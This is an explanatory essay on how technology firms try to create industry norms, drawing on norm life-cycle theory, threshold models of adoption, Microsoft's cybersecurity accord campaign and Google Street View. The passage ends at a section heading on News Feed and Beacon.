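# How technology firms try to establish new norms, and when they succeed

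## What a norm is and how to tell that one has been accepted

Technology companies are subject to social norms, and they also try to create new ones. A company may tell the public that it is fair to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on whatever people have posted online. It may call its model "open" because anyone can download it, and hope that others adopt the term. It may say that a responsible developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, and press its rivals to do the same. Some of these attempts change what an entire industry regards as proper conduct, while others gather signatures but have no lasting influence. Political scientists have studied norm-making since the 1990s, mostly by governments and campaigners, and their concepts also apply to companies with some adjustments.

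### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given group, and breaking it draws disapproval or calls for a justification. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) report in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that scholars generally agree on the core of this definition, that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a particular identity. The standard depends on who is acting, so a judge should not dine with the defendant during a trial, even though the defendant's cousin may.

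The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives an everyday example of a norm, how close to stand to someone in conversation. A man who stands too close makes others step back and think a little less of him, though no statute covers it. Other regularities and rules can resemble norms. A woman who drinks coffee at eight every morning has a habit, and nobody minds if she switches to tea. A speed limit is a law, which binds because a legislature enacted it and the police can issue fines, even on a road where every driver thinks it absurd. The A4 sheet is a technical standard, which lets paper from any supplier fit the same printer. Paper cut to an odd size jams the printer, but nobody reproaches the person who cut it. A shop that takes back goods for thirty days has a company policy, and the shop next door is free to allow fourteen.

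These categories overlap. Most countries have a law about which side of the road to drive on, but drivers would be outraged at someone using the wrong side even without the law. Rules can also move from one category to another. Companies often try to create a norm by starting with a company policy, and they have succeeded when people expect the same conduct from companies that never adopted the policy.

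A sense of "ought" sets norms apart from other rules. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Finnemore and Sikkink quote, gives the general form of a norm: good people do X in situations A, B and C. This means that nobody who promotes a norm thinks it is bad, and that a norm can be both powerful and wrong. Slaveholders believed slavery was proper, and so did many people who held no slaves. An industry's acceptance of a norm therefore doesn't show that the norm is good.

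Scholars also distinguish norms that restrain conduct from norms that create a category. A norm against releasing untested models would restrain conduct, while a shared understanding of what makes a model "open" creates a category. Whoever defines that category also decides who may claim the credit that comes with the name.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of a norm, such as disapproval when someone breaches it or excuses for the breach, because they can't observe the norm itself. Excuses are often more revealing. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as evidence of an emerging norm against mines, since without one there would have been no need to explain. They separate the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour, because anyone who defines a norm as what people do can no longer ask whether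 norms affect what people do. They also treat a norm's strength as a matter of degree. A norm may hold only in some regions, or have wide agreement on some points and little on others.

### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into three stages, with a threshold between the first and the second. The actors, their motives and their methods differ from stage to stage.

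In the first stage, emergence, people or organisations called norm entrepreneurs work to get others to accept a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Military commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare medics and the wounded and still win.

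Persuasion of this kind relies heavily on framing, which means naming and describing an issue so that a proposed norm looks like a case of something people already accept. Campaigners against "female circumcision" won little support under that name, because many people think well of male circumcision. They gained far more support once they called the practice "mutilation" and presented it as a form of violence against women.

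Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain the motives of most norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They also need an organisation to work from, and the organisation's other work shapes which norms they promote. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify the benefits.

If the entrepreneurs win over enough adopters, the norm reaches its tipping point, the level of adoption after which others adopt it because so many already have. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that this rarely happens before one-third of all countries have accepted the norm. Their main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early American women's rights meeting, it took until 1930 for twenty countries, then roughly a third of the total, to give women the vote. Some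 forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic pressure.

The ban on anti-personnel land mines gained support faster. By May 1997 about sixty states supported it, again close to a third of all states, and by December 124 supported the Ottawa treaty.

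Whether a norm spreads depends on which actors adopt it as well as how many. An actor is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that actor's adoption. A country that neither made nor used mines could not be critical to a mine ban. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may well have helped to set off the rush to adopt it. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was influential because of its moral standing. Not every important state had to agree, since the norm spread even though the United States refused the treaty.

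In the second stage, the cascade, the norm spreads fast after a tipping point. Governments that have adopted it press the rest to follow, using praise, censure and sometimes material rewards or sanctions, while campaigners and international bodies monitor who complies. The Red Cross, for example, helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Latecomers give in because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

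In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people today discuss whether women should vote, for example. Norms reach this stage mainly through professional training and repetition. An internalized norm is hard to spot because people don't argue about it or make excuses for breaking it.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement never reached one internationally, even though many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol.

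The one-third figure is best read as a rough minimum for a system of sixty or more states. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. The figure comes from looking back at norms that did spread, so it is little help in estimating how many others reached a third and stalled there.

### What helps a norm spread

Finnemore and Sikkink also collect conditions that seem to favour success, and offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

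- Potential adopters need legitimacy. Governments that feel insecure about their standing should take up new norms most eagerly. One study they cite explains in this way why Japan, unsure of its place as a political leader, was more open than Germany to international norms about refugees.
- The promoter is prominent. Others copy states that they regard as successful and desirable models.
- The norm is clear. People can follow and police a specific rule more easily than a vague or complicated one.
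- It fits with norms that people already hold. The ban on chemical weapons drew strength from an older prohibition on poison. Such connections are seldom obvious, and somebody has to argue for them.
- The timing is right. Wars and depressions discredit old ideas and send people looking for new ones.

Some scholars add that a norm's content affects whether it spreads, and that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to harm is short. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons ban, disagrees. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that were not banned, so their horror cannot explain the ban. This dispute is relevant to AI because the chain from a company's decision to an injured person is often long.

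### Two kinds of dispute

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that the life cycle model is too linear. The model implies that conflict over a norm ends once the norm reaches its tipping point, but contestation, meaning open dispute over a norm, continues long after adoption. Scholars have described even the prohibition of torture as eroding. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the subject of the dispute is what matters.

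A dispute over a norm's application is about whether the norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there, as when someone says "This was not really a breach." A dispute over its validity is about whether the norm should bind anyone at all, as when someone says "there is nothing wrong with breaching it."

Their example of the first is the responsibility to protect, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2005. It requires each state to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and requires other states to act if that state fails. Governments have argued over it ever since. When Myanmar's military rulers turned away foreign help after Cyclone Nargis, France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the norm, but others refused. Hardly anyone denied that states have a duty to protect their people, and the dispute made the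 norm more precise by clarifying that natural disasters fall outside it unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people.

The norm against commercial whaling, by contrast, was accepted and then weakened. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial hunts had stopped. Japan went on catching whales under an exemption for scientific research and worked hard to argue that this was legal, which meant conceding that the ban was valid. During the 1990s, whaling states and their allies instead claimed a right to use any natural resource sustainably, and accused Western environmentalists of deciding what the rest of the world may eat. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006.

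Deitelhoff and Zimmermann explain why the second kind of dispute does more damage. A norm survives violations as long as people still call them violations, because each condemnation reaffirms the standard. Once enough people doubt the obligation itself, they stop condemning breaches, others see that breaches have no consequences, and non-compliance can spread. The whaling case is better evidence that condemnation fades than that non-compliance spreads. Criticism of whalers weakened, but catches stayed small (Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales in commercial hunts in 2012), no doubt partly because fewer people wanted the meat.

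Two cases are thin support for a general rule. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) extends the comparison to six, including the torture prohibition and the transatlantic slave trade. It reaches the same result, but adds the condition that norms stay robust under disputes over application so long as these do not become permanent. The condition matters because an opponent who would lose an open argument about a norm's validity can profess full support for the norm and then claim, every time, that it does not apply to the case at hand. In the four contemporary cases, disputes moved towards validity because the institutions in charge were seen as procedurally unfair. Anyone who writes rules for others without consulting them risks the same result.

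### When the promoter is a company

Unlike the campaigners in the classic cases, companies usually stand to earn money from a new norm, or at least hope to avoid losing some. *The Role of Business in Global Governance* (Flohr, Rieth and colleagues, 2010), a study by a team of German political scientists, examines why companies become norm entrepreneurs at all. Two members of the team summarise the results in *Vom Business Case zum Public Case?* (Wolf and Schwindenhammer, 2011). The researchers looked at 256 companies that had helped to set or develop norms in six voluntary schemes, on subjects such as bribery, labour conditions and sustainability reporting. For 185 of them, the researchers found only one sign of such activity. Only ten companies, including Shell, BP, Rio Tinto, Deutsche Bank and UBS, were active in three or more of the schemes.

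All ten companies operated under widely differing national rules, so they had an interest in a common standard, which would lower the cost of adapting to each country and hold competitors to the same requirements. Campaigners across borders were also watching them, which gave them an interest in keeping public acceptance of their business. Managers' moral convictions mattered less than the prospect of doing good while also benefiting the company. However, the researchers also found companies that took part because they saw public problems as partly their own responsibility, because of their home country or internal culture. Both kinds of company joined only flexible schemes, and those driven by self-interest preferred schemes whose members were all companies.

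This evidence addresses why companies promote norms but doesn't show whether the norms catch on. It also comes from companies that were already active in promoting them. Many multinationals face differing rules and public scrutiny and do nothing, so these two conditions cannot be enough to make a company promote norms. Wolf and Schwindenhammer add that companies with famous brands or products on shop shelves are more vulnerable because they have more reputation to lose.

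People are more suspicious of a norm when its promoter stands to profit from it. Military commanders had no reason to suspect that Dunant would gain from the Geneva Convention, but rivals and regulators have good reason to ask what a company gains from a standard it recommends. The norm can still be a good one even if the suspicion is fair. In the early 1990s BASF, Ford, Shell and a few other companies began to publish environmental and sustainability reports, no doubt partly to improve their image, and this made it look improper for other companies to say nothing on the subject.

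Unlike campaigners, a company can also build a norm into its products and contracts. A messaging app that shows senders when someone has read their message changes how soon people expect an answer, without anyone arguing for the change. Bartley, in *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, describes companies pushing standards through their supply chains as a form of private authority. Shell, for instance, refuses or cancels contracts with suppliers that do not follow its code of conduct, and Wolf and Schwindenhammer note that the people subject to the code have no influence over its content. A supplier may follow such a code without agreeing with it. Conduct that spreads through product design or contracts can therefore look like a norm well before people have accepted it as one.

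The idea of a tipping point is also shaky when applied to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, because there are so few of them. A third of the world's states in 1997 meant some sixty governments, while a third of frontier developers may mean two or three firms. Almost any frontier developer may therefore be a critical actor. How much a holdout matters depends on the norm. If one developer refuses to publish reports about its models, the others' reports remain useful. But if the norm is not to build a dangerous system, one refusal can defeat it, and the other developers know this when they decide whether to sign.

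### Four tests of success

According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), scholars measure the strength of a norm by its legal character and institutionalization, by compliance and implementation, and by how far actors agree on it. They often combine these measures, and they have often reached competing conclusions. For norms that companies promote, four tests cover most of these measures.

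1. Peers say they accept the norm. They sign it, repeat it or write it into their own policies. This is the cheapest form of evidence, since an organisation can adopt a rule on paper and carry on as before, a gap that sociologists call decoupling.
2. Those who depart from the norm justify themselves. They plead an exception or deny the breach, as the United States did over mines in Korea. Open indifference is a bad sign, and so is a reply that the norm was never legitimate.
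3. Breaches draw a penalty. It may be public criticism, a lost contract, staff who resign or a fine, so long as the company would rather have avoided it.
4. Conduct changes, and changes because of the norm. A company that does what it would have done anyway adds nothing here.

A norm can pass some of these tests and fail others. States widely endorse the responsibility to protect but apply it inconsistently. By 2013, whale catches had stayed low, but the condemnation that once backed the whaling ban was fading. The United States failed the first test on land mines by refusing to join the treaty, but it still met the second. The fourth test is the hardest to judge for a company norm because outsiders rarely know what the company had planned before.

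There are four competing explanations for why some company norms succeed and others fail. The persuasion view is that companies succeed when they convince others that a norm is right, and that once enough have adopted it, the rest imitate them. The practice view is that companies succeed by making a practice so common that people come to accept it, whether or not anyone ever approved it. The enforcement view is that a voluntary rule holds only when someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, can punish a breach. The delay view is that companies offer voluntary rules mainly to delay legislation, so for them a norm succeeds when legislators decide they can wait.

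## Firms succeed by persuading others and being imitated

On the persuasion view, one company's policy becomes everybody's standard as other companies copy it. Suppose a respected company starts publishing the results of safety tests on its products. Journalists and job applicants soon ask its closest rival why it publishes nothing. The rival could reply that such tests are pointless, but people trust the first company, so the rival publishes its own results. A third company then has to explain why it doesn't do what the other two do. After a few more companies publish, any that don't are expected to justify it, and new companies copy the practice without asking where it came from.

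Companies have an advantage over campaigners in establishing norms. Hurel and Lobato, drawing on Flohr and colleagues, argue in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018) that campaigners mostly try to change other people's conduct through argument, lobbying and shaming, while a company usually starts with its own conduct and offers it for others to copy. A company that has paid for a safeguard has shown that the safeguard is affordable. It also wants its competitors to pay for it too, a motive that Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, in a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), describe as "levelling the playing field".

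Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has stated this view unusually plainly. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for any model that reached certain dangerous capabilities. When it published the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the original would work.

- "An internal forcing function": staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, and would therefore develop them faster.
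- "A race to the top": other AI companies would introduce similar policies, and would compete to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them. In time such policies might become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws.
- More consensus about risks: once a model reached a dangerous capability, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
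- Help with the hardest safeguards: Anthropic expected that some later ones, such as stopping misuse by state-level attackers, would probably be too difficult for one company. It hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate.

The race to the top depends on other firms imitating Anthropic, and the plan for consensus depends on persuading others with evidence. The forcing function could work even if nobody copied Anthropic. Anthropic also hoped for government help because setting a good example has limits, and some safeguards are beyond any single company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, but Anthropic concluded in 2026 that other parts of the plan had not worked out.

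### Why similar industries can end up far apart

Whether rivals follow a first mover depends on how many others each one wants to see act first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that threshold, the benefits of acting start to exceed the costs. His main example is a riot, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose costs or benefits depend on how many others make the same choice.

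In a hypothetical group of six firms, each will publish its safety tests once a certain number of the others have. Firm A has a threshold of 0, so it will publish whatever the others do. Firm B has a threshold of 1, firm C of 2, and so on up to firm F, which waits for all five of the others. Once A publishes, B does too. That makes two firms, which is enough for C, and D, E and F then follow in turn.

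If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and the other thresholds stayed the same, A would still publish. Every other firm would be waiting for at least two firms to publish first, so adoption would stop at A.

In both cases, the number of adopters in the next round equals the number of firms whose threshold is no higher than the current number of adopters. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process ends when F(r) = r, because nobody new has a reason to join. According to Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, complete adoption requires that, for every number of adopters short of the full group, more members than that number have a threshold at or below it. The second industry fails this condition at one adopter, since only A has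 a threshold of 1 or less.

| Thresholds of the six firms | Average threshold | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

An industry's average reluctance is a poor guide to how many of its firms will adopt a norm. The industries in the second and third rows are equally reluctant on average, but five firms adopt in one and only one firm adopts in the other. In the last row, every firm is willing to follow a single example, but no firm goes first. The industries in the first and second rows differ only in that one firm in the second waits for two rivals to adopt instead of one, yet an observer would probably call the first industry responsible and the second reckless.

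The same thing happens in larger, less tidy examples. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) is a little under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is a little over.

So a company's proposed norm may fail even if its rivals were quite willing to adopt it. A norm's spread also doesn't show that the firms adopting it were persuaded, which is awkward for the persuasion view. A firm's threshold reflects all its reasons for and against adopting a norm, whatever they are. Firm F may publish its tests only because it would look odd as the last holdout, while its managers think the exercise is useless. Granovetter was arguing partly against sociologists who inferred shared norms from shared conduct. His model supports the view's claim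 about imitation but leaves open whether anybody was persuaded.

In the model, a policy can spread further if a respected firm adopts it first. Granovetter allows some people's behaviour to count for more than others', as when a friend has twice the influence of a stranger. In the stalled industry, an obscure firm would remain the only adopter. But if the other firms admire A and count it twice, B and C see the equivalent of two adopters and join, and D, E and F follow.

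It also shows how an industry could lose a norm, assuming that firms drop a practice by the same rule by which they took it up. When all six firms in the first industry are publishing, F can stop without affecting the others, because none of them was relying on F. But if B stops, F sees only four others publishing and needs five, so it stops too. E then sees only three and needs four, so it stops, followed by D and C, leaving only A. An industry that loses one early follower may therefore lose nearly all the others.

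In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly on their thresholds. When Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of acting out of turn, outcomes became more predictable, because someone would occasionally act early and prompt others who would otherwise have kept waiting. This effect is much stronger in large groups, so an industry of six firms can't rely on it.

### How large a committed minority has to be

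Granovetter did not test his model on people, but Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested a closely related idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, that a small group can overturn an established convention if it is large enough and never gives in. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired each group's members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choice and their partner's, and didn't know how many people were in the group.

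Every group soon settled on a single name. Confederates then joined the groups and always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. Persistence was their only advantage, because they had no more status or money than anyone else.

In five of the groups, confederates made up 21 per cent of the total or less, and they never established the new name. On average, only 6 per cent of the other participants were using it at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and the new name won a majority every time. With 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the participants adopted it, and with 31 per cent everyone did. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

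Other laboratory work supports threshold models. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), a threshold model correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96 per cent of the experimental societies. When participants could set the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high, so norms that harmed the group survived.

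We can be more confident that a tipping point exists than that it is 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that the figure is not universal, and their own model gives a lower one when people have shorter memories. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues note in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2022) that minorities of very different sizes, some of them extremely small, have tipped groups in theory and in experiments. The figure is also not comparable with the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink observed, because those were governments that somebody had won over, while Centola's quarter were people instructed never to change their minds.

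A more serious problem with applying the result to a handful of rival firms is that they may not gain by matching each other. Nobody loses anything by calling a face one name rather than another, and everyone gains by matching. Firms choosing a file format, or settling what a word will mean, are in much the same position. But a firm that delays a product to test it loses from the delay however many rivals do the same. It may even do best if all its rivals test and it doesn't.

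Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) examine this difference for environmental norms in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*. A traveller choosing between a two-hour flight and an eight-hour train ride will fly if she cares only about her own convenience, even if everybody else takes the train, so for people like her there is no tipping point. Many other people will take the train if enough others do. They have a tipping point, but the more they have to give up, the higher it is. It is easier to persuade people to switch off the light in a public bathroom. Berger and colleagues conclude that the same intervention can tip one population, barely affect another and provoke a backlash in a third.

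A firm has no sense of fairness of its own, but its customers and staff may have one, and if they desert a firm that is slow to adopt a norm, it has a reason to follow. The strength of that reason varies from norm to norm. Where it is weak, a few committed firms can set an example for years without reaching a tipping point. They may also not stay committed. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* observes that those who move first on a collective problem are often worse off for it, even when everyone has reasons to change. Unlike Centola's confederates, who lost nothing that mattered to them by holding out, a company may lose sales.

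The small number of firms also matters, because a single frontier developer might be able to block a change. In a group of 24 people, six confederates could get the others to switch over many rounds, and no single participant could prevent it.

If this is right, persuasion and imitation should work well for norms that require little sacrifice or that benefit adopters once others share them, and badly for restraint that requires a large sacrifice. Microsoft's campaign against cyberattacks is a rough test, because it asked other companies for a fairly small sacrifice and governments for a large one.

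### Microsoft's campaign against cyberattacks

Microsoft promoted rules for conduct in cyberspace for years before many other companies joined it. Tim Maurer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recalls in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that Microsoft was the only industry representative at many of the meetings he attended. When Microsoft proposed norms for governments in 2015, some officials asked why it had none for industry. It added some in 2016, and critics asked why no other company was advocating norms.

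On 14 February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" at the RSA security conference. Governments would promise not to target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure, and would help companies contain attacks and recover from them. They would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding, selling or exploiting them. They would also show restraint in developing cyberweapons, work to prevent their spread, and limit their own offensive operations to avoid mass damage.

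Smith compared technology companies' role in protecting civilians from cyberattacks to the Red Cross's wartime role under the Geneva Convention, and wanted the industry to become a neutral "Digital Switzerland". Gorwa and Peez remark that a profit-making company has an obvious reputational interest in such a comparison.

They also suggest why Microsoft took this on. In 2007 it became the first company to take part in PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Customers' trust in Microsoft suffered after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme by leaking NSA documents in 2013. On Gorwa and Peez's reading, which they offer as one among several, the company first made concessions, then publicly committed itself to higher standards, and finally tried to bring its competitors up to them. Smith described the next step partly as an attempt to "create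 a floor" and prevent a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's race to the top follows the same reasoning, but with the emphasis on raising standards rather than keeping them from falling.

That next step was the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018, which bound companies rather than governments. The first 34 signatories included Facebook, Cisco, Dell and Nokia. They promised to protect all customers whatever the motive for an attack, and not to help governments launch cyberattacks "against innocent citizens and enterprises". They also promised to help users and developers protect themselves, and to work together on software flaws and threats. By July 2019 the Accord had 110 members.

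This looks like the imitation that the persuasion view predicts, at least among smaller firms. Gorwa and Peez read the members' public statements and found that many used the Accord to associate themselves with prestigious firms. Avast, a Czech maker of antivirus software, announced that it had joined Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and thirty other "tech giants". Facebook, Cisco and Oracle published no statement. Only 40 of the 110 members issued one, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

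Events also helped. Maurer points to WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malicious software that caused several billion dollars of damage in 2017. FedEx and the shipping company Maersk each reportedly lost about $300 million. After that, directors who had ignored Microsoft's arguments for years found the subject hard to avoid. Microsoft's example mattered, but for some time before the attacks few firms had followed it.

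The Accord was also easy to sign. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* (2018) asked who would decide which citizens were "innocent", and what a signatory would do if a government demanded private data because of an urgent threat. The Accord's text covered neither point. Members promised to report publicly on their progress, but nobody was to check it. By contrast, the Global Network Initiative, an older scheme on privacy and censorship, has independent assessors review its members every two years. In the threshold model, a vaguer norm lowers every firm's threshold because joining commits the firm to less. A promoter can usually attract more signatories by asking for less, so their number is a poor measure of the norm's strength.

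Some of the most important companies did not join the Accord. Apple, Amazon and Google had not signed by June 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, and Google was still absent when Gorwa and Peez counted the members a year later. There were no firms from China, Russia or Israel either. Gorwa and Peez find Google's absence puzzling, since the text was so flexible that signing would have demanded little of it, and they leave the question open. An admired first mover attracts firms that want to be seen beside it, but a firm of Microsoft's rank may gain little standing by following Microsoft and may prefer to lead something else. Google was promoting its own proposal on how governments should obtain digital evidence from companies. Siemens, IBM and others had a rival Charter of Trust, and its signatories had not joined the Accord as of June 2018.

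The campaign returned to governments in November 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which his government had planned closely with Microsoft. (This is not the 2026 Paris Call on AI.) Its nine principles include protecting elections and the core infrastructure of the internet, preventing the theft of intellectual property, and stopping private parties from "hacking back" at their attackers. Dozens of countries and hundreds of businesses and other organisations supported it. The United States, Russia and China, which are all critical to a norm against state cyberattacks, did not support it at the launch.

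Scholars who assessed the campaign found little effect on states. Governments told Microsoft that plenty of frameworks already existed, and they struggled to see what a new convention would add. Hurel and Lobato concluded in 2018 that the case showed companies gaining a place in a debate previously limited to states, more than it showed a successful norm. Gorwa and Peez were harsher about the Accord, judging that its provisions were neither shared nor understood among the signatories.

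Governments were also unwilling to condemn breaches of rules they had drafted themselves, so Microsoft's proposal had little to build on. In 2015 a group of experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not attack critical infrastructure in peacetime. When hackers struck Ukraine's electricity grid that December, many observers wondered why nobody called it a violation. Governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, which came a few months after Smith's speech, but as Broeders and van den Berg note, none was willing to say that the attack had broken international law.

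A norm can recover from such a start. All these assessments came within about three years of Smith's speech, whereas women's suffrage took decades to reach its tipping point. But the early pattern fits the argument that norms spread less easily when following them requires a sacrifice. Over a hundred companies made a promise that required little of them, while the governments that would have had to give up a weapon kept it.

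## Firms succeed by making a practice common before it is approved

Microsoft asked governments to accept its rules, and they could refuse. A company can avoid that risk by starting a practice without asking, continuing while people object, and waiting for them to get used to it. By the time a court or legislature is ready to decide, customers and other businesses may depend on the practice, so a ban would take something away from them.

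A company's main advantage is speed. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) quotes Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, on why Airbnb could expect to survive laws against short-term rentals. Its opponents had to notice it, argue about what the existing law meant, and then propose, amend, pass and enforce new rules. Wong thought Airbnb would become a global business before they finished, and that most of the public would probably support it by then.

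### Google Street View

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) describes four stages by which Google and similar companies get people to accept the collection of their data: incursion, habituation, adaptation and redirection. Its main example is Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs.

Incursion means taking something undefended without permission. In 2007 Google sent out cars with cameras on their roofs and published the pictures as Street View. Peter Fleischer, its privacy counsel, wrote that people in public spaces don't expect the privacy they have at home, and that anyone could ask Google to remove their image. This left the people in the pictures to object, and many did. In April 2009 residents of Broughton, an English village, blocked a Street View car, and the campaign group Privacy International complained to the British regulator on behalf of more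 than 200 people. John Hanke, who ran Google's mapping products, replied that Google would finish covering the country that year.

The cars were also recording data from home Wi-Fi networks. When German officials raised this in 2010, Google denied that it had collected any personal content, then admitted that it had stored some passwords and entire emails. It blamed a single engineer. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later found that he had told colleagues at least twice what the software collected, and that project leaders had sent his documentation to the whole team.

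During habituation, the company continues while investigators work, and outrage fades. The FCC first wrote to Google in November 2010, received five documents and no emails in reply, and didn't report until April 2012. It fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the inquiry but found that collecting unencrypted Wi-Fi data did not break the Communications Act, as the lawyer David Silverman explained at the time. Google settled with 38 American states for $7 million in 2013. That year a federal appeals court read the wiretapping law more strictly, in a lawsuit that Google later settled for $13 million. Zuboff points out that Google escaped lightly because little law applied, which doesn't mean that society approved. Meanwhile, Street View kept growing, and by its tenth birthday it covered 10 million miles of road in 83 countries, according to PetaPixel's *Germany vs Google* (2024).

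Adaptation comes when authorities force a company to change and it satisfies them with a change that Zuboff considers superficial. DW's *Street views* reported that Google let German residents have their homes blurred before it published the pictures, which it had not done in the other 23 countries where it offered Street View. More than 244,000 people applied, equal to under 3 per cent of the nearly 8.5 million households in the twenty cities concerned, according to DW's *Privacy concerns* (2010). But the concession was hardly superficial, because it left the German pictures of so little use that Google stopped updating them, as 9to5Google's *Google Maps Street View returns to Germany with first new captures* (2023) recounts.

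In the last stage, redirection, the company changes its methods just enough for the disputed data collection to look compliant. Google's cars stopped collecting Wi-Fi data, but the company told Canada's privacy commissioner that it would use people's phones to locate networks instead. In 2023 it brought Street View back to Germany with new pictures. It also dropped the old blurring requests, so anyone who still wanted their house blurred had to ask again, according to Virtual Streets' *Google to update Street View in Germany this year* (2023).

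The photographs taken by Google's Street View cars are good evidence that firms succeed by making a practice common before it is approved. The Wi-Fi data that the same cars collected alongside them for three years is evidence against it. Google defended the photographs but called the interception a mistake, conceding that reading people's emails was wrong. People could see the photographs and found them useful, but they couldn't get used to an interception they didn't know about. A company that hides a practice avoids early objections, but it also gives people no chance to get used to the practice. AI developers had this problem when authors learned what had gone into training data.

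Zuboff's own examples suggest that her four stages describe what a company tries better than they predict whether it will work. She calls the sequence predictable, but besides Street View and Gmail she lists three products that Google later withdrew. It closed Google Buzz in 2011, stopped selling Google Glass to the public in 2015 and shut the consumer version of Google+ in 2019.

Zuboff also says that people habituate through some mixture of agreement, helplessness and resignation, which are very different things. Hanke told a reporter that the protests were part of a cycle in which people came to understand what Street View was and what they needn't worry about. Zuboff thinks Google wore people down. The protests would fade under either explanation, so the fact that they faded doesn't show which is right.

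### Why people put up with practices they dislike

People often comply because objecting takes effort and leaving is hard. A default setting applies to everyone who never opens the settings page, including those who would have chosen differently. Someone who leaves a social network gives up years of photographs and messages (a switching cost) and loses touch with friends who stay (a network effect).

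Suppose a woman dislikes a site's new privacy settings as much as she would dislike paying £3 a month, but leaving the site would be as bad for her as losing £10 a month. She stays. If every user is in her position, the owner could make the settings three times as unwelcome without losing anyone. Most of the £10 is the loss of her friends' company. If they all moved together, each might lose only £1, which is less than the £3 they lose by staying, but nobody gains by moving first. The users are in the same position as the firms in Granovetter's stalled industry.

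The site's managers see only that nobody left, so they may sincerely believe that people are happy with the settings. Users can make the same mistake about one another. Each may dislike the settings but assume from everyone else's behaviour that the others approve. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. American courts often ask how much privacy a person could reasonably expect, so the legal case against a practice can weaken once the practice becomes common. People can therefore come to treat a practice as a norm even though few of them ever agreed to it.

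### News Feed, Beacon and a new "social norm"

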